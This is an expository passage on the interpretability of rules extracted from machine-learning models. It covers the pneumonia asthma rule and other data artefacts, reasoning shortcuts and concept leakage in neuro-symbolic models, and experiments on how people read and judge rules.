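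The condition might also reflect how often a patient has been tested. The feature is the highest calcium reading on record, and the highest of many readings tends to exceed the highest of a few. If each reading had a 3% chance of exceeding 10.1, a patient with two tests would have a 6% chance of satisfying the condition, and a patient with 20 tests would have a 46% chance. People whose hypertension is hard to control see doctors often, as do people who have taken any prescription drug for years. Frequent testing could therefore explain the link with beta-blockers, which have no well-known effect on calcium.

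### The asthma rule

The best-known puzzling condition is a history of asthma. In a 1990s project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, a rule learner found that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, including a neural network and the rule learner, on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. That article doesn't print the asthma rule, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner found it in one of the project's datasets.

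Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A program that used the rule to decide who could go home would have withheld the care that lowered their death rate.

The team decided against using the neural network, although they had found the asthma rule only in a separate model trained on the same data. They inferred that the network must have learned the pattern too. They could have repaired that problem, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive unusually intensive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team preferred models such as logistic regression. It had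 also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find and change its asthma weight. The team's worry seems justified, because when Caruana and colleagues fitted a more transparent model to the same data two decades later, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk.

The accuracy the team gave up depends on the dataset and the measure. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived.) On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues also used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, in groups ranging from 10% to 60% of the total. The death rate among the selected patients never differed by more than one percentage point between models.

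### When an accurate rule gives bad advice

Invented figures show how asthma can predict survival and still be dangerous:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 10,000 | 1,100 | 11% |

Of the 1,000 asthma patients, 65 (6.5%) died, so "asthma means lower risk" is an accurate rule for these hospitals. But under ordinary care, asthma patients die nearly twice as often as other patients. The rule describes the death rate among asthma patients who get their usual treatment. Someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs the death rate among asthma patients who go home, which the rule doesn't provide.

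Cooper and colleagues, who worked on the project, stated that their approach assumes a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption probably fails for asthma patients. A trial that sent patients home at random would test it, but would be unethical. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, report a rule set that labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low-risk. Of these, 15 died, which met the doctors' target of 1%. But all of these patients had received hospital care, so the result can't show how many would have survived without it.

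Choosing a different outcome to predict can help. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data that included patients treated at home, and counted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes, along with deaths. An asthma patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would then no longer appear to be low-risk.

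Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on its use. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana pointed out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep it. He also warned that deleting the asthma feature doesn't solve the problem, although the 2015 article lists deletion as a possible repair. Deletion probably fails because a network could still partly infer who had asthma from proxies in the pneumonia data, such as wheezing.

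Proxies also make it unsafe to infer a mechanism from a formula. *Explainable and interpretable models for predicting early-onset hypertension* takes the presence of anxiety in its formulas as support for the view that chronic stress responses help raise blood pressure. It also cites correlations between features and the models' predicted hypertension. But a feature with a large weight in a formula will tend to correlate with that formula's output whether or not it affects the body.

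### Who gets into the data and what gets written down

The asthma rule could reflect which patients were admitted to hospital as well as how they were treated. All 14,199 patients were in hospital, and doctors had decided whom to admit. Suppose that half of all pneumonia cases are mild, with a 2% death rate, and half are severe, with a 20% death rate, and that asthma affects neither severity nor these death rates. If doctors admit every asthma patient but only the severe cases among everyone else, 11% of the asthma patients in hospital will die, compared with 20% of the others. Asthma would then look protective even if everyone received the same treatment. The 2015 article presents intensive care as the explanation, but in Caruana's 2017 account the doctors said only that asthma patients "probably" went straight into hospital, and probably sought help sooner too. Neither account separates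 the effects of admission, treatment and seeking help sooner.

One remedy is to model the decisions along with the outcomes. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) does this for patients who go through a series of human decisions before anyone records an outcome. Its results on hospital data suggest that women face a slightly higher threshold for admission to intensive care than men. A rule learned only from the admitted patients would reflect that difference, though none of its conditions would refer to it.

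How data was recorded can change what a condition means. The pneumonia database used zero for both normal and missing values, so 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Nearly everyone covered by a rule with the condition "heart rate ≤ 40" would therefore have a normal or unrecorded heart rate, rather than a dangerously slow one.

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, found two similar problems in the records of 24,508 intensive care patients. One involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15 (fully responsive). Staff couldn't assess patients with a breathing tube, and the database gave these patients the lowest score. Among patients with scores below 8, 28% of the 1,236 without a tube had died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 with one. A rule about low coma scores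 would therefore mostly describe patients with tubes, and the combined death rate of about 20% is close to theirs.

Another hospital might do the opposite. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) notes that staff sometimes enter the minimum score for heavily sedated patients and sometimes the maximum, and that habits vary between intensive care units. The same condition could therefore cover different kinds of patient in different units.

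The other problem involved an oxygen ratio that is higher when the lungs work well. More than half of the patients had no value, and the data preparation filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Two of the rules that puzzled doctors had cut-offs just above that, at 336.67 and 342.31. Those cut-offs excluded everyone with a filled-in value, and about 60% of the patients with real measurements had breathing tubes, so the ratio served as a proxy for having a tube. The doctors had expected a high ratio to mean low risk, and they were right about patients without tubes. Among patients above 336.67, 4.6% of those without tubes died, compared with 13% of those with them.

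### Why a threshold need not be a natural boundary

A decision tree has to put its cut somewhere, even if risk rises smoothly. Suppose the risk of a disease climbs steadily from 0% at a reading of 0 to 100% at a reading of 100, and a hospital's patients are spread evenly over that range. By the usual criteria, the best single cut is at 50. In a second hospital, where the disease works the same way but no patient has a reading above 60, the best cut is at 30.

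Other thresholds come from human decisions. In the transparent pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which can change people's health insurance and how soon they seek care. The second could mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or be an artefact of the model. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana warned that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human, social or policy effects. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) studies such effects. If doctors start a treatment when a measurement passes 5.0, patients at 5.1 may do better than patients at 4.9. A rule extractor could find that step, and a reader could mistake it for a change in the disease.

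A threshold can also come from the definition of the outcome being predicted. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) gives the example of sepsis, which doctors diagnose partly from a rise of two or more points in an organ failure score. That score depends on thresholds for clinical measurements, so a model that predicts sepsis from the same measurements can rediscover those thresholds. A reader who finds them learns how sepsis is defined but nothing new about the disease.

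*Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* recommends comparing a learned threshold with the ones specialists already use, in the same units. A match can have several explanations, including all of those above. A mismatch isn't necessarily a fault. When Caruana and colleagues replaced continuous measurements with ranges that medical experts had chosen as clinically meaningful, their model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

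Rounding a threshold to make it more familiar changes the condition. La Cava and colleagues suggest that "calcium at least 10" would be more intuitive than "above 10.1", and their diagram of the model shows "above 10". If a laboratory reports one decimal place, "at least 10" starts at 10.0, "above 10" at 10.1, and "above 10.1" at 10.2. Counting the patients whose highest reading was 10.0 or 10.1 would show whether the difference matters.

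### Investigating a condition case by case

These examples suggest an order of steps for investigating any condition that is clearly named but whose significance is unclear. The calcium condition is again the example.

1. List the cases that the condition covers, and mark those whose prediction would change without it. For calcium, these are probably a few dozen charts at most, and a person can read them all.
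2. Compare them with near misses, meaning patients who are similar in every other term but whose highest calcium reading was just too low. Anything that the covered patients share with the near misses can't explain the condition.
3. Vary the threshold. If 9.9 and 10.3 predict about as well as 10.1, there is no reason to look for a meaning in 10.1.
4. Look for correlated features, including ones that the model never received, such as the number of blood tests or the clinic.
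5. Ask domain experts what they would expect before showing them the rule's answer, since people readily find reasons for a rule they have already seen.
6. Test the proposed explanation on other data, preferably where rival explanations predict different results.

For the last step, the three explanations of the calcium condition are easy to tell apart in principle:

| What high calcium might mark | What the records should show |
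|---|---|
| Patients who take their diuretics | Calcium rises after the first prescription and falls if the drug is stopped |
| An overactive parathyroid gland | Calcium is high before any treatment, and hormone tests are abnormal |
| Patients with many blood tests | The association disappears when each patient contributes one randomly chosen reading |

La Cava and colleagues tested their method by retraining models without some primary care practices, then predicting resistant hypertension at those practices. The models predicted it about as well there, but this doesn't show that the calcium condition would reappear or that it means the same thing elsewhere.

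When a rule is extracted from a neural network, the list of cases it covers needs two extra columns for the network's prediction and the actual outcome. If the network predicts low risk for a group that does badly, the rule describes the network's mistake, and there is no medical pattern to explain. If the rule and the network disagree, the pattern may come from the extractor.

A clause that Baugh and colleagues extracted from their breast cancer network in 2025 shows why it helps to check whom a clause covers before researching what it might mean. The clause is "feature_2 > 197.3 AND feature_3 > −13.1", and only its first condition can exclude anyone. If the numbering follows the columns of the public dataset and the values are raw, feature_2 is blood glucose in mg/dL. The clause would then link cancer to very high glucose, far above the 126 mg/dL at which doctors diagnose diabetes from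 a fasting sample. But the highest glucose value in the dataset is 201, so the clause covers a handful of people at most. On the same assumptions, another clause in the listing already covers everyone of ordinary age and weight, so the glucose clause changes nobody's classification.

Gennatas and colleagues applied the fifth and sixth steps to a whole listing. They derived 126 rules from boosted decision trees, not a neural network, and asked 15 clinicians to judge the risk of the patients each rule described, without showing them the actual death rates. Each clinician took about 41 minutes. They then ranked the rules by risk, once using the clinicians' judgements and once using the data, and studied the rules whose ranks differed most. This is how they found the coma scores and the filled-in oxygen values.

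When the clinicians and the data disagreed, the clinicians were sometimes wrong. They underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen and high bilirubin, although both are known to affect mortality, and they seem to have overestimated the effect of being over 80 in patients whose bodies were otherwise working well. Removing the rules with the most disagreement made predictions worse on the original data but better on later patients from the same hospital. Keeping only the 53 rules on which the clinicians and the data agreed most closely made predictions worse again.

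## Correct decisions with wrongly named concepts

A column called "calcium" in a hospital record contains calcium readings, but a concept that a network learns from images may not match its name. The network can apply a correct rule and make correct decisions even though its "pedestrian" condition doesn't detect pedestrians. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Researchers have studied correct decisions with wrongly named concepts mainly in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with rules that people write in advance. The network predicts which concepts are present in an image, and the rules turn those concepts into a decision. Training usually compares only the decisions with the right answers, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The concepts take their names from the rules, and training doesn't check whether those names match what the network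 detects.

### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the problem with a self-driving car that follows this rule:

stop if and only if (pedestrian OR red light)

Suppose the network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever it sees a red light:

| In the scene | Network reports | Correct decision | Car's decision |
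|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

Every decision is correct, because swapping the two conditions in an OR doesn't change the result. More training data of the same kind wouldn't fix the mistake, since the table already covers every possible scene. The mistake does show in the car's explanations. When someone steps into the road, the car stops and gives a red light as the reason.

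Now suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The emergency rule is "stop if and only if pedestrian":

| In the scene | Network reports | Correct decision | Ambulance's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

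With the two concepts swapped, the ambulance stops for an empty crossing and drives at a pedestrian. The concepts play different parts in this rule, so swapping them changes the decision whenever only one is present. A test with only scenes that contain both or neither would not detect the swap.

### When shortcuts are possible

Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a combination into a decision. The network has taken a shortcut if α(g) differs from g for at least one combination and yet

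β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses this condition to count the possible shortcuts. The count assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the decision. If the data include every combination of concepts and the network can learn any mapping, a decision that follows from M combinations contributes a factor of M^M, because the network can report each of the M as any of the M. For the car, "go" follows from one combination and "stop" from three, which gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 mappings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts, including the swap. A rule that gives a different answer for every combination has no shortcuts.

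Extra rules can reduce the number of unintended mappings. If the system also knows that red and green lights are never on together, the network can't report a red light when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a program that searches for every mapping a set of constraints allows, and a repair procedure that adds constraints to eliminate the unintended ones. Constraints can't always be added, though. For example, a system that adds digits would no longer be doing addition if its rule were changed.

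### How often networks take them

In a 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to identify two handwritten digits, using only their sum as the label. The training data covered every pair of digits. For each of three neuro-symbolic systems, they trained networks until 30 gave nearly perfect sums. In the three systems, 83%, 97% and 100% of these networks had learned a shortcut that gave the right sum from wrongly identified digits. For example, a network that processes both images at once could output "9 and 0" for every pair that adds up to 9. When the networks had to process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

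Separate processing isn't always enough. In another version, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The networks' F1 scores were between 85 and 99 out of 100 for the sums, but at most 0.3 for the digits.

The researchers also tested a system on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. It scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Shortcuts can't explain all of the difference, because a network trained only on concept labels scored only 60.3 on concepts. Some concepts are evidently hard to recognise, and the researchers note that some labels are poor.

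In 40,000 evaluations of networks doing arithmetic with handwritten digits, Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found 94 shortcuts, or correct answers based on misread digits. All 94 were multiplications with a product of zero, where one digit can be anything if the other is 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead. Twelve other answers also allowed shortcuts, but no network used one.

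Xu's figure is much lower than those from 2023 partly because it counts individual answers, not networks. Many of the 94 may also be ordinary misreadings that happened not to change the answer. The networks' general error rates would predict about 6.2 such cases per training run, and Xu observed 9.4.

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that it is hard to estimate how common shortcuts are outside benchmarks. Researchers built some of the benchmarks to allow shortcuts.

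### Remedies

**Labelling some concepts** is the most direct remedy. For the car, labelled pictures of a pedestrian without a red light, and of a red light without a pedestrian, would make the network less likely to swap the two concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network assigns a new image to the concept with the most similar examples. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image per digit can be enough to determine which digit is which. This depends on images of different concepts forming separate clusters, which is more plausible for digits than for street scenes.

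In the 2023 driving experiment, adding concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, about what training on concept labels alone achieved, but lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2. In the version with 16 pairs of digits, two of the three systems still had digit scores below 1 when given labels for some concepts. Also rewarding the networks for using all the digits about equally often raised those two scores to 88.0 and 98.6.

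Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks. If the car's network had to satisfy both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule in every scene, only three of the 26 shortcuts would remain. All three confuse "pedestrian only" with "both", which neither rule requires the network to tell apart. In a 2023 experiment with a few pairs of digits, networks trained only on sums had digit scores of about 0, and those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78. Networks trained on both scored at least 98.

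The tasks have to be chosen carefully, though. The 2026 introduction discusses a training set with two examples, one showing 4 and 5 and the other 3 and 2. It states that learning both the sum and the product leaves only the correct reading of the digits. But a network that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 would still get the correct sum of 9 and product of 20. An example that pairs 5 with 3 would rule out this swap.

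Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the image from the concepts it outputs. This discourages merging concepts, because a single name for pedestrians and red lights doesn't specify which to draw. It doesn't prevent swaps, since a network that consistently labels pedestrians "red lights" can still redraw them correctly. On the 16 pairs of digits, reconstruction alone left all three digit scores at 0.1 or lower. Redrawing a real street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

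Measuring uncertainty can show which concepts are affected by shortcuts, though it doesn't remove the shortcuts. Networks that have taken shortcuts are usually very confident about the wrong concepts. A method called bears therefore trains several concept detectors, often five to ten, and rewards them for finding different ways to reach the right answers. If one detector identifies pedestrians correctly and another swaps them with red lights, their disagreement shows that both names are unreliable. People can then label those concepts first.

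When the system averages the two detectors, it has to preserve the dependence between the concepts. In a scene with only a pedestrian, the average gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each. Treating these as independent would imply a 25% chance that neither is present, and so a 25% chance that the car should go, even though both detectors' outputs imply that it should stop.

### Concept leakage

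Labels for every concept don't guarantee that a network uses the concepts as named. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts labelled concepts and then bases its answer on those predictions. The predictions are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and a number can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the car's "pedestrian" concept takes these values:

| In the scene | "Pedestrian" value | Cut at 0.5 | Correct decision |
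|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | Off | Go |
| Red light only | 0.4 | Off | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | 0.9 | On | Stop |
| Both | 0.9 | On | Stop |

As an on/off detector, this is always right. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 reveals the red light, so the later part of the network can get every decision right from the "pedestrian" value alone. This is concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

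I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

If the four scenes are equally common, knowing whether a pedestrian is present provides 0.31 bits of information about the decision. The leaky value provides 0.81 bits, which is enough to determine the decision completely.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) demonstrates this with two concepts that combine the way the car's do. The predicted values for one concept also depended on the other concept and on the answer, and in one setting a single concept's value predicted both very well. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also makes a network harder to correct by hand. Someone who changes "pedestrian" from 0.4 to 0 to mark the road as clear would also erase the signal about the red light.

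Converting each concept's value to on or off removes the difference between 0.1 and 0.4. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests how much this helps by shuffling the concept labels before training, which makes the concepts meaningless. Models that used on/off concepts then performed at or near chance. One that used the full values was almost as accurate as before, so it can't have depended on the meaning of the concepts.

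Sources disagree about whether the cut removes leakage completely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats leakage as impossible by definition when the concepts are on/off and the network learns them independently of the answers. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage is weaker with on/off concepts but still present, possibly because mistakes also carry information. For example, a "pedestrian" detector that also responds to cyclists passes on another reason to stop.

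The cut can also make a model less accurate. If the list of concepts leaves out stop signs, the later part of the network may be able to detect them only through leaked information.

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, so leakage needs a separate test. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts whose true values are least related to the answer. If the network's values for those concepts predict the answer better than the true values do, the network's values are leaking information about the answer.

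Leakage is a particular problem for rule extraction when the extractor chooses its own thresholds. From the values in the table, it could produce:

```
IF pedestrian > 0.25   THEN stop
OTHERWISE              go
```

This rule has perfect fidelity and seems to show that the car ignores red lights. Barbiero and colleagues avoid this by always cutting at 0.5, but then the extracted formula can't express any leaked information that the network depends on.

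### Rules extracted afterwards

Swapping the names of the neurons in any extracted rule leaves its decisions unchanged. For example, the rule "stop if neuron 12 OR neuron 30 is active" makes the same decisions whether neuron 12 is called "pedestrian" and neuron 30 "red light" or the other way round. Someone who picks names that make the rule sound sensible could easily get them the wrong way round. It is safer to name each neuron based on images that activate it, provided that some of the images show a pedestrian without a red light and others show a red light without a pedestrian.

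The counts and percentages don't apply to extracted rules in the same way, because they describe systems whose rules and intended concepts people fixed before training. The 83–100% from 2023 is therefore not an estimate of how many extracted rules have misleading names.

Systems that learn their rules along with their concepts are a closer comparison. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied several that learn whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. For a version with only a few digits, they counted 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the system also learns the rule. With all ten digits, the systems that learned their own rules had F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.99 for the answers, but none scored above 0.49 for the digits. The learned rules scored around chance or lower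 when applied to the true digits.

Correct concepts don't guarantee a correct rule either. In another experiment, the training data contained no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. A network trained with labels for every digit scored 0.97 on the kinds of pairs it had seen but 0.40 on the missing kind. It reached 0.97 on the missing kind only when the researchers also trained its rule directly on the true digits. An extracted rule can likewise be wrong for combinations of concepts that were missing from the training data.

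Barbiero and colleagues had more success with a simpler task, in which a network classifies a single digit as odd or even. They had labels for all ten digits, and the extracted formula correctly listed 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as odd.

Reconstruction and training on several tasks can help an already trained network only if someone retrains it. Concept labels are still useful because people can use them to test names proposed after training. Renaming the concepts solves the problem if the network has learned the right ones under the wrong names, but no one-to-one renaming can separate concepts that the network has merged.

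Merging is less of a problem for someone who can choose the names freely. Two of the systems that Bortolotti and colleagues tested used only about two of the ten digit names and scored 0.07 for recognising digits. But the task only requires knowing whether each digit is odd or even, and two values are enough to record that. If that is what the systems recorded, a person extracting rules from them could correctly name the values "odd" and "even".

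## How people read rules, and what wording does

Readers can misunderstand a rule even when it has high fidelity and its names are right. Researchers often assess a listing's readability by counting its elements, without asking any readers. Kodavanti and colleagues call the total number of conditions a "proxy for explainability", and Shahrzad and colleagues count free parameters or decision points. Experiments with readers only partly support these counts as measures of readability.

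### Length and understanding

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how fast and how accurately people use rules. They told participants that a machine learning system had worked out which foods, or in another version which medicines, suited various aliens. Nobody has prior beliefs about alien diets, so participants had to rely on the rules. They chose a recommendation in simulation questions and checked one in verification questions. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good.

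The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept only those who passed a set of practice questions, between 52 and 70 per experiment. The table shows how much time each change added to a correct answer, estimated from their regression results.

| Change | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, foods |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lines instead of two | 9 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Five new concepts instead of one | 24 seconds | 24 seconds |
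| Defining concepts under a name instead of writing them out each time | 13 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Counterfactual question instead of simulation (length experiments) | 21 seconds | 14 seconds |

After correction for the number of tests, the effect of extra lines was statistically significant in only one version. According to the paper's text, this was the foods version, but the published p-values suggest it was the medicines version. The effects of new concepts and of naming them were significant in both versions.

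None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, but long listings may still be harder to understand than short ones. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they left more than half of the recruits out of the analysis, mostly for failing the practice questions. The experiments show that people who can already use such rules take longer with more complex ones, but they don't measure how many people would be unable to understand a long listing.

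In the length experiments, people answered counterfactual questions less accurately than simulation questions. Their odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high with medicines and less than a fifth as high with foods. So someone who can follow a rule to its answer may still be unable to say what would change that answer, which is often what people want from an explanation.

Counting conditions would also have ranked some of these listings in the wrong order. Suppose a concept has three conditions and appears twice. Writing it out both times takes six conditions, while defining it once and using its name twice takes five. The named version has the lower count, but Lage and colleagues' participants were slower with named concepts.

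Which of two rule lists is shorter can also depend on whether you count rules or conditions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) prints two rule lists learned from the same data on mushrooms. Each picks out all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. One has 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, and the other has seven rules with 35 conditions in total.

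Shahrzad and colleagues also use two statistical scores as proxies for interpretability, and these are further from what a reader experiences. One of them, the Bayesian information criterion, is

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L measures how well the model fits. A rule set with ten parameters incurs a penalty of 50 on a dataset of 150 flowers and 92 on a dataset of 10,299 activity recordings, but it is no harder to read in the second case.

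### Length and preference

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied which rules people find plausible, meaning which ones they are likely to accept. In five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 crowdsourcing workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The first experiment used 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. The rules in a pair usually had similar coverage and accuracy but different lengths.

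People did not prefer the shorter rules in any of the four domains. The correlation between length and preference, measured by Kendall's τ (which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no correlation), was close to 0 for traffic and films, 0.20 for cities and 0.37 for mushrooms. The mushroom figure comes from 250 judgments of only ten pairs, so it could depend heavily on those particular rules.

Preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily a mistake. In one pair of rules for deciding that a mushroom is edible, the short rule required only a smell of anise, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and a brown spore print. Someone who knows little about mushrooms might reasonably distrust a rule that depends on smell alone.

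People may also have preferred longer rules because these are more likely to contain one convincing condition, not because of length itself. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues asked workers to rate how relevant individual conditions or attributes seemed. Preference for the city rules correlated with the rating of a rule's highest-rated condition (τ = 0.31), and preference for the mushroom rules correlated with the rating of a rule's highest-rated attribute (τ = 0.27).

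These experiments measured whether people accepted rules, without requiring anyone to apply one. Earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review suggest that how acceptable people find a rule can differ from how easily they can apply it. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently with larger models. Kononenko found in 1993 that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. Adding redundant conditions to satisfy such experts may make a rule more convincing without making it truer.

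### Biases in reading rules

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, list 20 psychological effects that might distort how people read rules, and suggest remedies for nearly all of them. They acknowledge that they linked these effects to rules mostly from their own experience of machine learning.

The best-known example is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in demonstrations, and asked participants whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

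A long rule differs from the longer description of Linda because it makes a conditional claim. "IF A AND B THEN C" asserts that C is likely when A and B are both true, without asserting that they are. Adding B can never increase the number of cases the rule covers, so it is a fallacy to believe that the longer rule covers more. But adding B can raise the share of covered cases in which C holds, so a reader who believes that the longer rule is more accurate may be right.

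In experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, the rule "English-language films are rated bad" covered 995 films and was right about 518, or 52%. Adding the condition "released in 2010" cut the coverage to 55 films, of which 29 were bad, or 53%. The extra condition made almost no difference to accuracy, since 52% of the other 940 films were bad too. The usual 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the short rule and 13 for the long one. If one fewer of the 55 films had been bad, the short rule would have had the higher percentage.

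When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people the accuracy and coverage of film rules in 32 pairs, their preferences followed accuracy (τ = 0.24) but had no significant link with coverage (τ = −0.08). Among workers who didn't see these figures, preferences had no link with either. This is the clearest evidence that insensitivity to sample size, a known bias, affects how people read rules, though it comes from 160 judgments in one domain.

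The evidence about the word "and" is less clear. In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who aren't colleagues, so a reader might think that each added condition widens a rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the length experiment with extra test questions that workers could answer correctly only if they read "and" as a logician would. The preference for longer city rules disappeared (τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03), and the preference for longer mushroom rules weakened (from 0.37 to 0.28). But the new questions also caused more workers to fail the initial quiz and be excluded (up from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms), so those who remained may simply have been more careful.

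Most of the other biases on the list are plausible but untested on rules:

| Bias | Evidence from other psychology | Evidence from rules in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring sample size | Only 22% knew that a small hospital has more days with an unusual share of boys among its births | Accuracy affected preferences, coverage didn't |
| Reading "and" as "or" | About a quarter shaded the wrong area of a diagram | Extra test questions weakened the preference for long rules |
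| Favouring what one recognises | People usually judged the city they recognised to be larger | No clear link between preference and how prominent a condition is on Wikipedia |
| Confusing a rule with its inverse | About half gave mostly inverse probabilities | None |
| Favouring what comes first | 48% would buy a product if the description came first, 22% if the price did | None |
| Believing repeated statements | Repeated statements seemed more valid over time | None |

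Confusing a rule with its inverse could be the most dangerous of these mistakes. In the mushroom data, "IF the smell is foul THEN poisonous" covers 2,160 mushrooms and has no exceptions. Only 55% of poisonous mushrooms smell foul, though a reader could easily infer from the rule that they all do. Of the 5,964 mushrooms without a foul smell, 1,756 (29%) are poisonous. Printing those figures next to the rule would warn the reader, while printing only "100% accurate" might encourage the mistake.

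Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving counts such as "80 out of 100" instead of percentages, because people make fewer errors with them. They also recommend avoiding negations where possible. General studies show that negations slow people down and that people sometimes forget them. This advice is harder to follow for rules extracted from networks, because a condition such as "neuron 12 is not above 0.37" often has no positive equivalent, and replacing "not grass" with "bare ground" changes the condition.

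### New concepts and their names

Named concepts slowed people down in Lage and colleagues' experiments, but Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that such concepts should help when they make a listing much shorter. Their example is a rule for deciding whether an odd number of five conditions are true. The rule takes 16 clauses without intermediate concepts and eight with three of them. For ten conditions, it would take 512 clauses without intermediate concepts and 18 with them.

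In 2016, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested a similar idea in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* on 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in logic programming. The students read short logic programs that defined four family relations, such as grandparent, under the meaningless name "p". They answered seven questions about each relation, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob. Defining "great-grandparent" from "mother" and "father" takes eight rules, because each of the three links can be either. Adding "parent", which the researchers called "p1", reduces this to three rules.

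The extra concept, "p1", did not help in general. It came closest to helping with "great-grandparent", where it saved the most text, but only for students who saw "q1" and "q2" in place of "mother" and "father" and who answered the questions before trying to name the relation. Among these students, scores were about 1.6 points out of seven higher with "p1", but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

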